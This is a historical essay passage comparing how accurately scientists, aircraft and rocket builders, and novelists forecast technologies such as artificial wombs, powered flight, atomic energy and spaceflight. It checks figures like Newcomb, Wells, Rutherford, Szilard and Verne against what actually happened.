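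Some of Haldane's medical forecasts were excellent. He attributed the menopause to the loss of a substance made by the ovaries and expected doctors to treat its effects once chemists could isolate and synthesize that substance. Doctors were prescribing oestrogen for this by the 1940s. Edison and Russell wrongly expected medicine to do without drugs. Edison said in 1903 that the doctor of the future "will give no medicine", though he correctly expected great advances in surgery and the study of bacteria. Russell thought that oxygen would abolish many diseases and that drugs and vaccination would be gone well before 2005.

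Haldane's most famous prediction was ectogenesis, or growing babies outside the body. He described it in an imaginary student essay written 150 years later, in which scientists produce the first such child in 1951, France produces 60,000 a year by 1968, and eventually fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman". These dates deserve little weight, since the essay also describes an escaped alga turning the sea purple. Haldane has so far been right only about fertilization. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, but her mother carried her in the normal way, and nobody has yet grown a human baby from conception to birth in an artificial womb.

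Fiction had already explored similar ideas. *Biotechnology and Speculative Fiction* describes a story about cloning, genetic engineering and the possibility of a cow carrying a human embryo, which appeared in May 1921 in a magazine that Hugo Gernsback published. Haldane added the connection to experiments. His student cites rabbit embryos that were transferred between females and others that were grown in serum for several days.

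Churchill repeated the prediction in 1931 and added that people could produce human beings with stunted minds to tend machines. His essay drew on fiction as well as science, since it referred to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, Karel Čapek's play about artificial workers.

His forecasts about food were more original. He wrote that people would grow a chicken's breast or wing separately instead of raising the whole bird. Singapore approved the sale of chicken grown from cells in 2020, about 40 years later than he predicted, though very few people eat it. He also expected new strains of microbes to do "a great deal of our chemistry". Human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria went on sale in 1982, a year later than he predicted.

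Nearly all the scientists expected food production to move off farms, but farms still produce almost everything people eat. Haldane expected a complete synthetic diet within 120 years and thought agriculture would become a luxury. Bernal expected artificial foods to match natural ones in flavour and texture, Thomson wanted tanks of algae and yeast, and Maxim predicted meals in tablets. Wang noticed the same mistake in *Popular Mechanics*, where scientists proposed fats from petroleum and biscuits from sawdust, and thinks they overestimated how much people would want such products. Their knowledge of chemistry helped them judge what a laboratory could make, but was little help in predicting what people would choose to eat.

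### New materials and space

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal wrote that predictions about the material world were at first "almost a business of mathematics". He expected chemists to design new materials to a molecular specification, and plastics, synthetic fibres and carbon-fibre composites support that prediction. He also thought the age of metals would soon pass, but the world now makes about fifteen times as much steel each year as it did in 1929.

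Bernal described early spaceflight accurately. He predicted that rockets would carry enthusiasts in cramped vessels, that the first voyages to other worlds would not land, and that travellers returning to Earth would abandon their craft and parachute down. Yuri Gagarin left his capsule and parachuted to the ground in 1961, and the first crew to reach the Moon, in 1968, orbited it without landing. Bernal also proposed sails driven by sunlight, which a Japanese spacecraft used in 2010. Nobody has built the hollow globes he proposed, which would be ten miles across and each house 20,000 or 30,000 people.

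He was less careful about new physics. He suggested that a Professor Japolsky's "magnetofugal waves" might already have solved both space travel and wireless power, but nothing came of them.

Bernal's scheme included colonizing space and replacing much of the human body with machinery. He gave the whole scheme "about an even chance" of happening but set no deadline, so nobody can say whether he was right.

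The SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* says that science fiction writers drew on ideas from this scientist's essay for decades and that Olaf Stapledon acknowledged its influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). Later stories about space colonies are therefore poor evidence that novelists foresaw such colonies independently.

Thomson, who had won a Nobel Prize, was more restrained. He reasoned that better control of defects in crystals could make metals up to a hundred times stronger but hardly any stiffer. Architects would therefore rely more on parts under tension, and buildings might resemble "the masts and rigging of a sailing ship". Cable-stayed bridges and tent-like stadium roofs fit this description, but most buildings do not. The physicist Philip Morrison, reviewing the book in 1956, admired its use of rough calculation to work out what was possible. He also mentioned its forecasts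 of nuclear cargo submarines travelling at seventy miles an hour and of large-scale climate control. Neither has been achieved so far, but Thomson's forecasts covered the century to 2055.

Thomson accepted that revolutionary discoveries would almost certainly upset his predictions. Physicists had misjudged the chance of such discoveries before. Sanchez Ron recounts in *The Past is Prologue* that Albert Michelson apparently said in 1894 that scientists had probably established most of the basic principles of physics. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. Nobody foresaw quantum mechanics either, and much of modern technology depends on it.

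Short-term forecasts have the same problem. A physicist writing in Physics Today compared a scientific committee's 1986 forecasts with the next five years of research and found that the forecasts "pale compared to the reality". Scientists could not have predicted such discoveries by extending known techniques. Imagination was not reliable either, since science fiction writers missed the transistor too.

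### Hope and alarm

Peter Bowler's *A History of the Future* (2017) describes a long public argument between enthusiasts for technology and pessimistic critics, many of them literary authors. On artificial wombs, for example, the scientist Haldane and the novelist Aldous Huxley largely agreed about what biologists might be able to do but disagreed about whether it was desirable. Haldane's imaginary student thinks artificial wombs have caused real losses but have greatly improved the human race through selection. Huxley made them part of the nightmare in *Brave New World* (1932).

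Scientists, poets and novelists all contributed to To-day and To-morrow, a series of more than a hundred short books, so the division between scientists and literary writers was less clear there. According to the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*, the series began with Haldane's book. The philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell replied to him in *Icarus* (1924), warning that powerful groups would use science to become more powerful. Max Saunders's study of the series, *Imagined Futures* (2019), presents it as progressive writing that looked beyond the disillusionment of the years after the First World War.

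Among the eight forecasters here, optimism depended at least as much on when they wrote as on their profession. Before 1914 the inventors and the essayists were all cheerful. Every prediction that *The Saturday Evening Post* quotes from Watkins was meant as an improvement, and T. Baron Russell subtitled his book "The Expectations of an Optimist". After the war, Haldane opened his lecture with a memory of shellfire and asked whether science would turn against mankind, and Churchill feared that it might destroy civilization. The war did not discourage everyone, however. In 1923 the *New York World* introduced its experts' predictions for 2023 with the words "There's a good time coming" (quoted in Dragin's *Future Shock*), and Edison was still optimistic in 1926.

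### Panels that answered the same question

In September 1931 the *New York Times* asked eight eminent men about life in 2011. Abnormal Use's *Views of 2011 From 1931* quotes seven of them, and the scientists among them wrote little about their own subjects. Millikan looked to biology and hoped that President Hoover would bring scientific method into government. The physicist Michael Pupin expected workers to receive a fair share of the wealth they produced. Another physicist, Arthur Compton, thought that better communications would lead neighbouring countries to unite under continent-sized governments, which the European Union partly matches. He also correctly predicted that China would become more prominent.

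The two clearest numerical forecasts were far too low. The physician William Mayo expected life expectancy to rise from 58 to 70. Americans reached that level in the 1960s, and their life expectancy was about 78 by 2011. William Ogburn, the sociologist who later led the government's report on technological trends, thought the population of the United States would be 160 million and no longer growing. The population passed 160 million in the early 1950s and was over 310 million in 2011.

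Ogburn's predictions were much more accurate when they didn't include numbers. He predicted automatic factories, commonplace remote control, fewer farmers, more divorce, and women spending more of their lives outside the home. He wrongly expected poverty to disappear and the electron tube to remain humanity's most versatile tool. Several of his correct predictions extended trends already visible, but he made more checkable claims about technology than the physicists the blog quotes.

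*National Geographic*'s panel of July 1976 consisted of Isaac Asimov, the architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller, the publisher Gerard Piel, the lawyer Richard Babcock and the city planner Edmund Bacon, none of whom was a full-time researcher. College Towns' *Bicentennial on Semiquincentennial* found that they talked mostly about cities. Bacon correctly predicted that decaying city centres would revive. Piel correctly predicted that population growth would slow in developing countries as they became richer, but he wrongly expected the end of suburbia. Both men thought that oil was running out, yet the world now uses far more of it than in 1976.

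Asimov made the boldest predictions. He predicted that every citizen would be able to communicate instantly with every other, and he was largely right. He also suggested underground cities and colonies on the Moon or in space, none of which exist. The panel looked as far ahead as 2076, so these may still come true.

In 1987 the Writers of the Future contest, a competition for new science fiction authors, asked contributors what life would be like in 2012. This came closer than the other panels to a direct comparison of writers and scientists, because everyone answered the same question with the same 25-year horizon. Smithsonian Magazine's *Worldwide Economic Collapse* describes all 24 contributors as science fiction writers, but they included two particle physicists, Gerald Feinberg and Sheldon Glashow. Wharton's *What Science Fiction Writers In 1987 Predicted For 2012* reprints 14 of the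 letters.

Three novelists predicted the world's population in 2012. Asimov expected 8 to 10 billion, Benford nearly 8 billion and Gene Wolfe fewer than 6 billion. The actual figure was about 7.1 billion. In 1987 the population was about 5 billion and growing by roughly 90 million a year. Continuing that increase for 25 years gives about 7.3 billion, which is closer than any of the three predictions.

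Novelists were also too optimistic about space. Benford expected Moon bases and a completed expedition to Mars, Wolfe predicted small numbers of people on the Moon, and Roger Zelazny foresaw much industry in orbit. The physicists avoided this mistake, since Feinberg did not mention space and Glashow discussed only President Reagan's missile-defence programme, which he correctly expected to achieve little.

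Many of Glashow's other predictions were wrong. He predicted that Japan would dominate the world economy, that doctors would have effective cures for multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease, and that crime would threaten American society. The rate of violent crime in the United States fell by more than a third between 1987 and 2012. He was right that the gap between rich and poor would grow and that AIDS would still infect millions of people a year, but wrong that it would be the leading cause of death. Nearly all of these subjects were far from particle physics, his field. Feinberg kept to technology and predicted that engineers would build with individual atoms as easily as they built large objects. Researchers could move single atoms by 2012, but nobody could manufacture things that way on a useful scale.

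Among the novelists, Benford correctly predicted cheaper oil from shale, and Zelazny correctly predicted telecommuting and books published both electronically and in print. Neither the two physicists nor the twelve fiction writers were clearly better overall, and two people are far too few to represent scientists.

Wharton's verdicts show how easily a reader can misjudge such letters. He counts Frederik Pohl's prediction of a peaceful world as a miss, but Pohl wrote that the evidence pointed the other way and that he was betting "recklessly against the odds". He joked that nobody would be alive to read the letter if he lost. Wharton also suggests that Robert Silverberg's prediction may have been the most accurate, but it promised "terror, surprises, miracles, and glory", which is so vague that it could hardly have been wrong.

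None of the 14 letters described the web or the mobile phone. In 1976 Asimov had talked about instant communication between all citizens, but he used his two sentences to warn about hunger and complain about Reagan.

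## Flight and atomic energy: what each group said, and when

Every score so far compares people who chose their own subjects. A fairer test compares what builders, outside experts and writers said about the same technology in the same decade, when all could read the same published results. Powered flight around 1900 and atomic energy between 1903 and 1944 suit this test because all three groups wrote about them.

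This test is biased against sceptics because both technologies worked. Doubters look better when an invention fails. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, but the scientists were right. We can use two successful inventions to judge which arguments were sound, but not whether scepticism is usually a mistake.

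### Two arguments against flight

Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, argued in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888 that a true flying machine was "physically impossible". He reasoned that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, and that animals are better machines than any engineers can hope to build, so a flying machine could not weigh more than 50 pounds either. But he thought it would have to weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds with its fuel and engineer.

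Le Conte was right about the weight, since the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. He was also right about the engines of his time. In the conclusion to *Progress in Flying Machines*, Octave Chanute (1894) estimated that birds' flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds for each horsepower they produce in ordinary flight. The lightest engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. But by 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a steam engine that weighed only 8 pounds per horsepower. Le Conte mistakenly treated the quality of engines as fixed when it was improving quickly.

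Newcomb's argument was more mathematical. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a larger machine has less wing for every pound. Newcomb therefore expected the smallest possible machine to succeed first. He thought a watchmaker would build it and that it would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". Carrying a person, he argued, would take a new metal or a new force.

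He said a sheet of the metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs just over a ton but is far too flexible. Builders instead got the stiffness by joining two light surfaces with struts and wires, much as an engineer braces a bridge.

Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. He reprinted most of that article, with parts of the earlier one, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). There he imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to lift a button. A machine twice the size could carry two or three buttons, but not more than four. He asked how many times it could be enlarged this way and still work, and whether any size would carry a human being.

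Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had already replied that a designer could avoid the problem by, in effect, combining many small machines. Newcomb accepted this and said that his law applied only to machines of the same shape. He still thought the practical difficulties might be insurmountable, because nobody had explained how to combine the machines' forces.

Newcomb also thought that a flying machine could not land safely and that if its engine failed, it would fall "a dead mass" and kill the pilot. Published experiments had already contradicted this. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 flights without an engine between 1891 and 1896, according to Chanute (1904), whose own gliders made several thousand more without an accident. Lilienthal died in a crash, but these flights showed that a machine could land safely without power.

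In his most notorious sentence, Newcomb wrote that it had been shown, about as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The sentence appears in the 1906 book but not in the 1901 article. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it after Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, in stages, in 1911. Another popular quotation, in which Newcomb calls flight "unpractical and insignificant", may not be genuine, because Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* could find no original source for it.

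The same collection suggests that Newcomb became more confident in his doubts about flight after the Wrights had flown. In 1903 he wrote that success would need a different kind of progress from invention, but that past experience did not force this conclusion. In the book, this need was "quite clear to me". He had also written that the twentieth century would "quite likely" reveal natural forces that let people fly between continents, but in the book he called this only "not impossible". By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles, though many people still doubted the reports.

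### What doubling the size really does

Newcomb's arithmetic about weight and area was correct, but he mistakenly compared the two machines at the same speed. He knew speed mattered, because earlier in the essay he had explained that a flat surface moving fast enough could support any weight.

The lift on a wing is proportional to its area times the square of its speed. A machine with eight times the weight and four times the wing area needs twice as much lift from each square foot of wing. The square of its speed must therefore double, so it must fly about 1.4 times as fast.

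It also needs a stronger engine. In level flight, the power needed equals drag times speed. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, drag grows eightfold with weight. Since speed grows 1.4 times, power has to grow by 8 × 1.4, or about 11 times, which is about 1.4 times as much power per pound of machine as before.

This answers Newcomb's question about the watch-case. If his machine were two inches across and flew at two miles an hour, doubling its size eight times would make it about 43 feet across, slightly wider than the Wrights' machine. It would have to fly 16 times as fast, or 32 miles an hour, and would need 16 times as much power per pound. The Wrights' machine flew at roughly that airspeed with an engine of about 12 horsepower.

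The same arithmetic does limit size. Chanute estimated in 1894 that an aeroplane just large enough for one person could fly with an engine weighing 50 pounds per horsepower. Each doubling in size would divide the allowable weight by 1.4. After five doublings it would be about 9 pounds per horsepower, just enough to allow Maxim's engine, and a sixth doubling would rule that engine out. Higher speeds also make taking off and landing more dangerous.

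The strength of materials also limits a machine's size. Doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies the load on each strut by eight but the strut's cross-section by only four, so the stress in the material doubles. Designers then need stronger materials or a different structure. Thicker parts could also reduce the stress, but they use up weight that could have gone to the engine or passengers.

All these limits change as engines, materials and designs improve. A Boeing 747-400 can weigh about 875,000 pounds at take-off, more than a thousand times as much as the Wrights' machine, but has only about eleven times the wing area. Each square foot of its wing supports about a hundred times as much weight, mainly because it flies much faster.

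Newcomb applied the scaling argument much more successfully to airships. A balloon's lift grows with its volume, so doubling its dimensions multiplies the lift by eight but the air resistance at a given speed by only about four. In 1901 he doubted that airships would ever carry passengers under ordinary conditions. Two years later he suggested that one at least 200 feet across and 800 feet long might be much faster than an Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg* of 1936 was 804 feet long and about twice as fast as the best liners. It was narrower than he proposed and used diesel engines instead of the steam engine he had imagined.

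### What the builders expected

Chanute accepted the same law and concluded that inventors should build small machines. He divided flight into ten problems and thought all of them could be solved. The most important one still unsolved was balance, since lack of it had caused almost every failure. He expected success, perhaps "at no very distant day", from an aeroplane with fixed, curved wings that would first use the wind for power and later carry an engine. The Wrights did almost exactly this, flying gliders for three years before they added an engine.

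Maxim's test of 1894 had already shown that a large machine could lift itself. His aeroplane weighed 8,000 pounds and had a 363-horsepower steam engine. Chanute reported that at 36 miles an hour the air supported its whole weight, and that it then broke the rail holding it down and crashed. Newcomb knew about Maxim's work, but took the lack of further trials as evidence that the difficulties were insurmountable. Chanute blamed poor stability, which he thought a better design could correct.

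Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, was an astronomer like Newcomb, but he experimented with flight himself. His steam-driven models made three flights of about three-quarters of a mile each in 1896. His full-sized, piloted machine failed on 7 October and 8 December 1903. *The Langley Aerodrome* explains that the machine, like a large bird, needed speed before it could rise, so Langley launched it from a catapult. Chanute blamed the launching gear for the failures but also thought the machine looked like an enlarged copy of the models, which would have made it very frail. If so, Newcomb's law was a useful warning against enlarging one design, though it did not rule out flight.

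Wilbur Wright gave *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) as a lecture to engineers in Chicago in the same month that Newcomb's first article appeared. He said inventors had already partly solved the problems of wings and engines, and the main remaining problem was balancing and steering the machine in the air. Newcomb hardly discussed this problem. Chanute introduced the lecture by saying engineers had until recently "fought shy" of the subject of flight, which had a bad reputation.

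On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four flights. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*.

Experience building aircraft did not help people much in predicting when flight would come. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901, just after coming home from a disappointing season of gliding, that people would not fly for fifty years. Time magazine gives the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made one of the first flights in 1903.

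They were no better at predicting what aeroplanes would do to society. In 1894 Chanute doubted that any would carry more than ten passengers or compete economically with trains and ships. He predicted speeds of 40 to 60 miles an hour soon after the first successful flight, and perhaps 100 to 150 eventually. These figures were right for the early decades but much too low for later ones. He also thought aircraft could not drop bombs accurately, and hoped that the horror of air warfare would make wars rarer.

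The Wrights' success did not change Chanute's mind. On 30 December 1903, less than two weeks after they flew, he told American scientists that aeroplanes were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He gave the scaling law as a reason and added that they could not carry enough fuel for long journeys. Charles Lindbergh flew nonstop from New York to Paris in 1927.

Orville Wright seems to have agreed with him. *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert* (2020), a blog's reprint of an old newspaper item, reports Wright's view that the aeroplane would never do much passenger business. The journalist summarises this view but quotes Wright directly as saying that the aeroplane was faster, cheaper to run and easier to handle than any other flying machine.

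### Wells on aircraft and submarines

Wells chose not to use fiction for his book of forecasts, *Anticipations* (1901; second edition 1902). He explained that a story has to be definite, so it cannot set out alternatives, and that "the very form of fiction carries with it something of disavowal". His forecast about flight relied on the work of aircraft builders. He thought anyone who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Maxim and Chanute would expect a successful aeroplane long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950".

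Read literally, Wells's forecast of a working aeroplane before 1950 was correct, because one flew in 1903. But Mullins's rule in her study of long-term forecasts would treat 1950 as the predicted year and allow an error of about 15 years, so the forecast would fail, being 47 years off. Wells was right to expect a working aeroplane within the century, and he disagreed with a much more eminent authority about it, but he was far too cautious about the date.

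Like the builders, he was wrong about air transport, which now carries more than four billion passengers a year. He said in a footnote that he did not doubt flying would become practical, but thought it not "at all probable" that it would seriously change transport and communication. He wrote that people tend to get giddy and have to come down to earth to live.

Wells's fiction had been bolder. In *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), set in about 2100, large aeroplanes carry passengers to and from landing stages in London. Wells presented only the footnote as what he expected to happen, though a lenient scorer could count the novel as the better forecast.

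Wells was much better on air warfare. He expected balloons and aircraft to direct artillery, fight for control of the sky and then bomb the losing side far behind its lines. He thought an army that lost control of the air would be fighting blind. Aircraft were doing all these things by 1918, although Wells had set such battles in 1950. His machines were less convincing. His main fighting craft was a winged airship that rose and sank by squeezing its gas-bags and attacked balloons by ramming them with a steel prow.

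Wells's forecast about submarines was one of his worst. He wrote that he could not imagine one doing anything but "suffocate its crew and founder at sea", and expected it to have only a small role in harbours and narrow waters. He also thought that ships sent to attack merchant vessels would soon be caught. The British navy had already ordered its first submarines in 1900. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in little more than an hour, and German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships during the war. Crabtree rated about 80% of the book's predictions at least partly right, which is consistent with errors like this.

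The table compares the five forecasters. A dash means that the person made no clear prediction of that kind.

| Forecaster | Feasibility | Timing | Form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Conte, outside expert | Wrong | – | – | – |
| Newcomb, outside expert | Wrong about aeroplanes, right about airships | – | Partly right about airships | Wrong |
| Chanute, builder | Right | Right but vague | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
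| Wilbur Wright, builder | Right | Much too late | Right | – |
| Wells, essayist | Right | Right but very cautious | Mostly wrong | Right about war, wrong about transport |

The builders and Wells clearly judged the feasibility of flight better than the two outside experts did. But Wells was confident because he had read about the builders, so his forecast does not show that novelists had a separate insight. Arthur C. Clarke later attributed errors like Newcomb's to a failure of nerve.

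### From Soddy's lectures to a novel

In the essay where he ruled out the aeroplane, Newcomb also marvelled that a few specks of a newly discovered substance, radium, contained enough power to start a railway train. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, who were studying radioactivity in Montreal, calculated in 1903 that a radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as a chemical one, and possibly a million times as much.

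Fiction had already mentioned energy on this scale. The SF Encyclopedia singles out Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895) as the most surprising example. In it, a mad scientist says that a grain of matter holds enough energy to lift 100,000 tons nearly two miles. Einstein's 1905 equation gives about twice that much energy for a grain (about 65 milligrams). Nobody had discovered radioactivity when Cromie wrote, so he had no measurement to go on, and the close match was probably luck.

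In a 1904 lecture to British military engineers, Soddy said that anyone who learned to control the release of atomic energy would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. His popular lectures in Glasgow in 1908, published the next year as *The Interpretation of Radium*, were more hopeful. In them he imagined a society that could turn deserts into gardens and thaw the poles. But radium and uranium release their energy at a fixed, slow rate, and nobody knew how to speed it up.

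Wells dedicated *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. In one scene, which takes its physics from Soddy, a professor holds up a bottle of uranium oxide and tells his audience that it contains as much energy as 160 tons of coal. One of his listeners grows up to live in the world that such energy creates.

| In *The World Set Free* | Where the idea came from | What happened |
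|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms hold vast energy | Soddy | Right |
| In 1933 a scientist learns to make heavy elements radioactive | Soddy posed the problem, and Wells invented the solution and the date | Physicists first made elements radioactive in 1934, but reactors and bombs rely on fission |
| Atomic engines enter industry in 1953 | Wells | A nuclear power station first supplied a grid in 1954, but atomic cars never arrived |
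| Aircraft destroy cities with "atomic bombs" in 1956 | Soddy had warned of a weapon, and Wells imagined the bomb and the war | The United States bombed two cities in 1945 |
| Each bomb goes on exploding for weeks | Wells, by analogy with radioactive decay | Wrong |
| The survivors create a world government | Wells | Wrong |

Wells's bombs use an invented element that gives off half its remaining energy every 17 days. They burn like small volcanoes and leave the ruins too dangerous to enter. An airman lifts one by its handles, bites off a stud to start the reaction and drops it over the side. The bombs of 1945 weighed more than four tons each and released nearly all their energy in about a millionth of a second. Wells correctly predicted a weapon that could destroy a city and leave radioactive material behind, but he was wrong about how it would work.

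Wells deserves little credit for the dates, remarkable as they look, because he chose them to suit the plot. He delayed the war in this novel partly to give his scientists time to make the discovery. In a preface written in 1921, he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that he tended to set events late to avoid shocking sceptical readers.

### Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's chain reaction

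In September 1933, Rutherford, by then the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, addressed a scientific meeting in Leicester. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

Rutherford was right that firing protons at nuclei could not supply power. In 1932 two members of his laboratory had split lithium nuclei this way, and each nucleus that split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei repel protons, and only one proton in many millions split a nucleus. The experimenters had to accelerate all the others too, so they used much more energy than they got back.

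Like Newcomb, Rutherford wrongly extended a sound argument about one method to every method. But he was an expert in the field. He had discovered the nucleus, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Rutherford may have been less certain in private. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, later recalled that Rutherford had advised him to keep an eye on the subject.

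Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. In recollections published after his death, he said that experts who declared something impossible had always irritated him. While crossing a street near Russell Square, he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, two neutrons would lead to four, then eight, and a large enough piece would keep the reaction going by itself.

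A chain reaction solves Rutherford's problem because the experimenter no longer has to supply the energy for each splitting. After 80 doublings, one neutron has led to about 10²⁴ splittings, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. Wells's explosion lasts for weeks because it has no chain reaction.

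Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but did not know which element would sustain one. Experiments with the candidates he favoured failed, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British navy, which held the patent, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just found evidence in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and withdrew his letter. Physicists in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

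In this case, being a builder did not guarantee good judgment about feasibility. Rutherford knew more about nuclei than anyone else alive, yet he was wrong about whether atomic energy was feasible. Soddy, his former partner, had correctly foreseen the prospect without knowing how to release the energy. Szilard, who by his own account had not yet worked in nuclear physics, found the principle for doing so. It was also harder for a sceptic to know better in 1933 than for Newcomb in 1903, because there was no nuclear equivalent of Maxim's machine or Lilienthal's glides.

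### A bomb in a magazine

Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline" appeared in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, while the American bomb project was still secret. In the story, an agent on another planet has to stop an enemy from using a bomb made of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Cartmill discusses how to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and why some of the story's scientists are afraid to test the weapon. American counter-intelligence officers questioned him and the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, about a possible leak.

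Campbell had suggested the plot and supplied much of the physics, which came from papers and articles published before wartime secrecy began, not from a leak. In 1940, American newspapers had reported the importance of uranium-235. The bomb in the story would not have worked, because it relied on a small explosive charge to let powdered uranium oxide run together in a cavity.

The idea of a uranium bomb probably deserved no more than a 2 on Arb's scale of difficulty by 1944, because physicists had discussed it openly until a few years earlier. The story was impressive as research and as a guess about what governments were doing. The SF Encyclopedia groups it with three earlier stories about atomic energy, two by Robert Heinlein and one by Lester del Rey, and attributes accurate predictions in science fiction generally to good research.

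### Was the fiction a forecast or a cause?

Wells's novel may have helped bring about what it described, since Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932, but Szilard's recollections give this only limited support. He said that the book made a great impression on him but that he regarded it as fiction. By his account, Rutherford's speech, rather than the novel, started him thinking about whether such things could happen.

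Wells's novel did affect what Szilard did next. Szilard said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and that this was why he did not want his patent to become public. He assigned it to the British navy in 1936 to keep it secret. He made these remarks long afterwards, but they are supported by a letter from March 1934, in which he sent pages of the novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst and suggested that writers might prove more accurate than scientists about the industrial uses of recent physics.

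Szilard was right about Rutherford, but he was unfair to scientists when he compared them with writers. Wells had taken the central idea from Soddy, so their agreement should count as one forecast. Wells added a world war fought with atomic bombs, which turned Soddy's general warning into something a physicist could remember twenty years later.

The bomb did not depend on Wells's novel. Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of fission while studying the products of uranium, and were not looking for a weapon. In early 1939 a French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie also showed that fission releases extra neutrons, and that May it applied for patents on power and explosives. Without Wells, Szilard might have been slower to worry about secrecy, but other physicists would still have found the chain reaction.

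## Spaceflight and computing: what each group said, and when

Novelists' record on both spaceflight and computing is more mixed than their interest in each subject would suggest. The historian Paul Carter, in *Rockets to the Moon*, traces fictional voyages to the Moon back to the satirist Lucian, who wrote one in about AD 160. Most writers paid little attention to computers until engineers had built them.

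### Verne's gun

In Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), an American gun club fires three men at the Moon from a cannon sunk into the ground in Florida. Verne was proud of his calculations. When Wells later sent travellers to the Moon with a substance that blocked gravity, Verne objected, "I make use of physics", and challenged Wells to produce the substance, according to Invention & Technology's *A Manned Moon Shot — In 1865*.

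Verne's shell leaves the gun at 12,000 yards (just under 11 kilometres) a second, only about 1% below the roughly 11.1 kilometres a second it would need to coast to the Moon without air resistance. But Verne thought air resistance hardly mattered, because the shell would cross the atmosphere in five seconds. The air in the path of the nine-foot-wide shell would have weighed about seven times as much as the shell. *From the Earth to the Moon*, a student physics poster by Billig, allows for air resistance and still puts Verne's speed only 2% too low, which must be far too generous.

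The acceleration would have killed the passengers. The barrel was 900 feet (274 metres) long, and the average acceleration, which is the square of the final speed divided by twice the barrel's length, comes to about 220,000 metres per second squared. This is 22,400 times the acceleration of gravity, which matches Billig's result. For a twentieth of a second, a 70-kilogram passenger would have weighed nearly 1,600 tonnes. Verne gave his travellers a cushion of water about three feet deep, which would have made almost no difference. The actual acceleration would have been even higher, because the explosive filled the bottom 180 feet of the barrel and left the shell only 720 feet to accelerate in. Keeping the acceleration down to ten times that of gravity would require a barrel more than 600 kilometres long.

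Some of Verne's other famous correct predictions are weaker than they look. Darling, in *From the Earth to the Moon*, converts the gun club's budget of $5,446,675 into $12.1 billion in 1969 money, close to the $14.4 billion he gives for Apollo 8. American prices rose less than threefold between 1865 and 1969, so the budget was worth only about $13 million in 1969 money. The SF Encyclopedia describes Verne's choice of a launch site near Cape Canaveral as accidental. Verne did have a reason for it, since a gun pointing straight up has to stand where the Moon passes overhead, which happens only within about 28 degrees of the equator. But rockets don't have this restriction, and one attraction of Cape Canaveral was the open sea to the east.

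### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published a workable method in 1903. A rocket gains speed gradually by throwing exhaust backwards. Each kilogram of exhaust gives it the same push, and the push has more effect as the rocket burns fuel and gets lighter. Adding up all the pushes gives the rocket equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × natural logarithm of (starting mass ÷ final mass)

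A rocket's mass ratio is its starting mass divided by its final mass. A rocket has to reach 11.2 kilometres a second to escape from the Earth, and the exhaust from liquid hydrogen and oxygen leaves at about 4.5 kilometres a second at best. Dividing 11.2 by 4.5 gives 2.49, which is the natural logarithm of about 12, so the rocket must weigh about twelve times as much at the start as at the end. About 92% of its starting weight is then fuel and oxygen. If the exhaust left at only 2 kilometres a second, roughly the figure for the German V-2 missile, the mass ratio would be about 270. Real rockets need somewhat higher mass ratios because gravity and air slow them down.

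It is very hard to build tanks, engines and a cabin that make up only 8% of a rocket's starting weight. Engineers avoid the problem by stacking one rocket on another and dropping each stage when it is empty. The mass ratios of the stages multiply, so two stages with ratios of about 3.5 can reach the same speed as a single stage with a ratio of 12. A rocket also avoids the violent acceleration of Verne's gun. At four times the acceleration of gravity, it takes nearly five minutes to reach escape speed.

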